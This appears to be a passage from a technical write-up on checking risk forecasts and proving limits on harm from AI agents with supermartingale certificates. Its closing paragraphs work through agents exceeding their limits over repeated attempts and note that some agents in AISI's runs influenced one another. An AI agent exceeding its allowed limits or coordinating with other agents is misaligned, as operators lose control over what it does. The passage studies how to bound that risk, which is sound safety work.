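The record of what a forecaster received is much weaker evidence that it used a piece of information than that it did not. A language model may receive a 50-page log that has no effect on its estimate. Even if the record shows that the sign was available, the tester still has to plant the sign in some cases and compare the estimates with those for similar cases that lack it.

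A forecaster that never received the sign may also have indirect information about it. If signed runs always took twice as long as others, a forecaster given the running time could infer the sign. An evaluator who checked the inputs only for the sign itself would then underestimate the forecaster's information.

An evaluator can also use a list of what the forecaster could have read to train a second model on all of that information, then compare the two on near misses. If the second model does better, the forecaster has left useful information unused. If it does no better, the information may be worthless or the second model may be poor. Neither the list nor the second model's training data includes signs that nobody recorded.

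### A bound that fixes the end states

If engineers know how a system moves from one state to the next, they can prove a limit on the risk without waiting for outcomes. They assign a number V(s) to every state s so that

V(s) ≥ 0 in every state

V(s) ≥ 1 in every state where the harm has occurred

E[V(s′) | s] ≤ V(s) in every other state

where s′ is the next state under the system's real dynamics. The probability of harm from the starting state s₀ is then at most V(s₀).

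We can see why by following each run until the harm occurs or the deadline passes. V never rises in expectation, so its average at the end is at most V(s₀). V ends at 1 or more in harmful runs and at 0 or more in the others, so this average is at least the share of harmful runs. That share therefore cannot exceed V(s₀). V is called a supermartingale certificate because a sequence that does not rise in expectation is a supermartingale.

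The consistency check compares estimates only with one another. A certificate has to be at least 1 where the harm has occurred, and the expectation comes from the system's dynamics, not from the forecaster's own revisions. In the next table, each forecaster's stage 1 estimate serves as V. Harmful endings have the value 100% and safe endings 0%, and stage 2 is left out because it adds no information:

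| V before the end | Value at the warning sign | Expected next value | Condition met at the sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 2% | 2% | 21% | no |
| Coarse | 5% | 21% | no |
| Slow | 11.5% | 21% | no |
| Informed | 21% | 21% | yes |
| Always 21% | 21% | 21% | yes |
| Always 100% | 100% | 21% | yes |

The constant 2% fails because a run with the sign has a 21% chance of reaching a state with a value of 100%. The expected next value is therefore at least 21%, whatever value a safe ending has.

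A constant forecast can still pass if it is high enough, so a certificate protects an operator against false reassurance but not against false alarms. Always forecasting 21% gives a valid upper limit, although the true risk at the start is 2%, and always forecasting 100% gives a limit that is valid whatever the true risk is. The false solutions of the Bellman equation described earlier, which put the starting risk at 51% and 100%, are also valid upper limits, although they are wrong as estimates.

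This approach depends on a trusted model of the dynamics. If the engineers' model includes the flag but not the sign, a flagged run has a 5% chance of harm in that model, so the coarse forecaster's 5% meets the condition. The proof is then correct for the model, but the limit is wrong for the 500 runs with the sign. ProbGuard's learned chain has the same weakness.

Engineers who are unsure of a transition probability can require the condition to hold for every plausible value. If they have watched 20 runs with the sign and seen no harm, the risk could still be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level, so V at the sign must be at least 14%. Sometimes they know the probability because they designed the mechanism that sets it. If a control blocks each attempted payment at random with 90% probability, a single attempt has at most a 10% chance of getting through, whatever the agent is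 trying to do.

Bouke derives such a limit for the number of attempts an agent may make. In the earlier example, with a 1% chance of exceeding its limits and a 1% chance of finishing properly at each attempt, an operator who accepts a 5% risk can allow five attempts. Bouke stresses that the limit on attempts holds only if the model is right and the chances stay the same. If the agent learned from its failures and really had a 2% chance of exceeding its limits at each attempt, five attempts would carry a risk of about 9%.

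Running many agents also raises the total risk. With the original chances, each agent has a 4.8% risk of exceeding its limits over five attempts. If 20 agents ran independently, the chance that at least one would exceed its limits would be about 63%. If they influenced one another, as some of the agents in AISI's runs did, that chance could be anywhere between 4.8% and 96% under the model.
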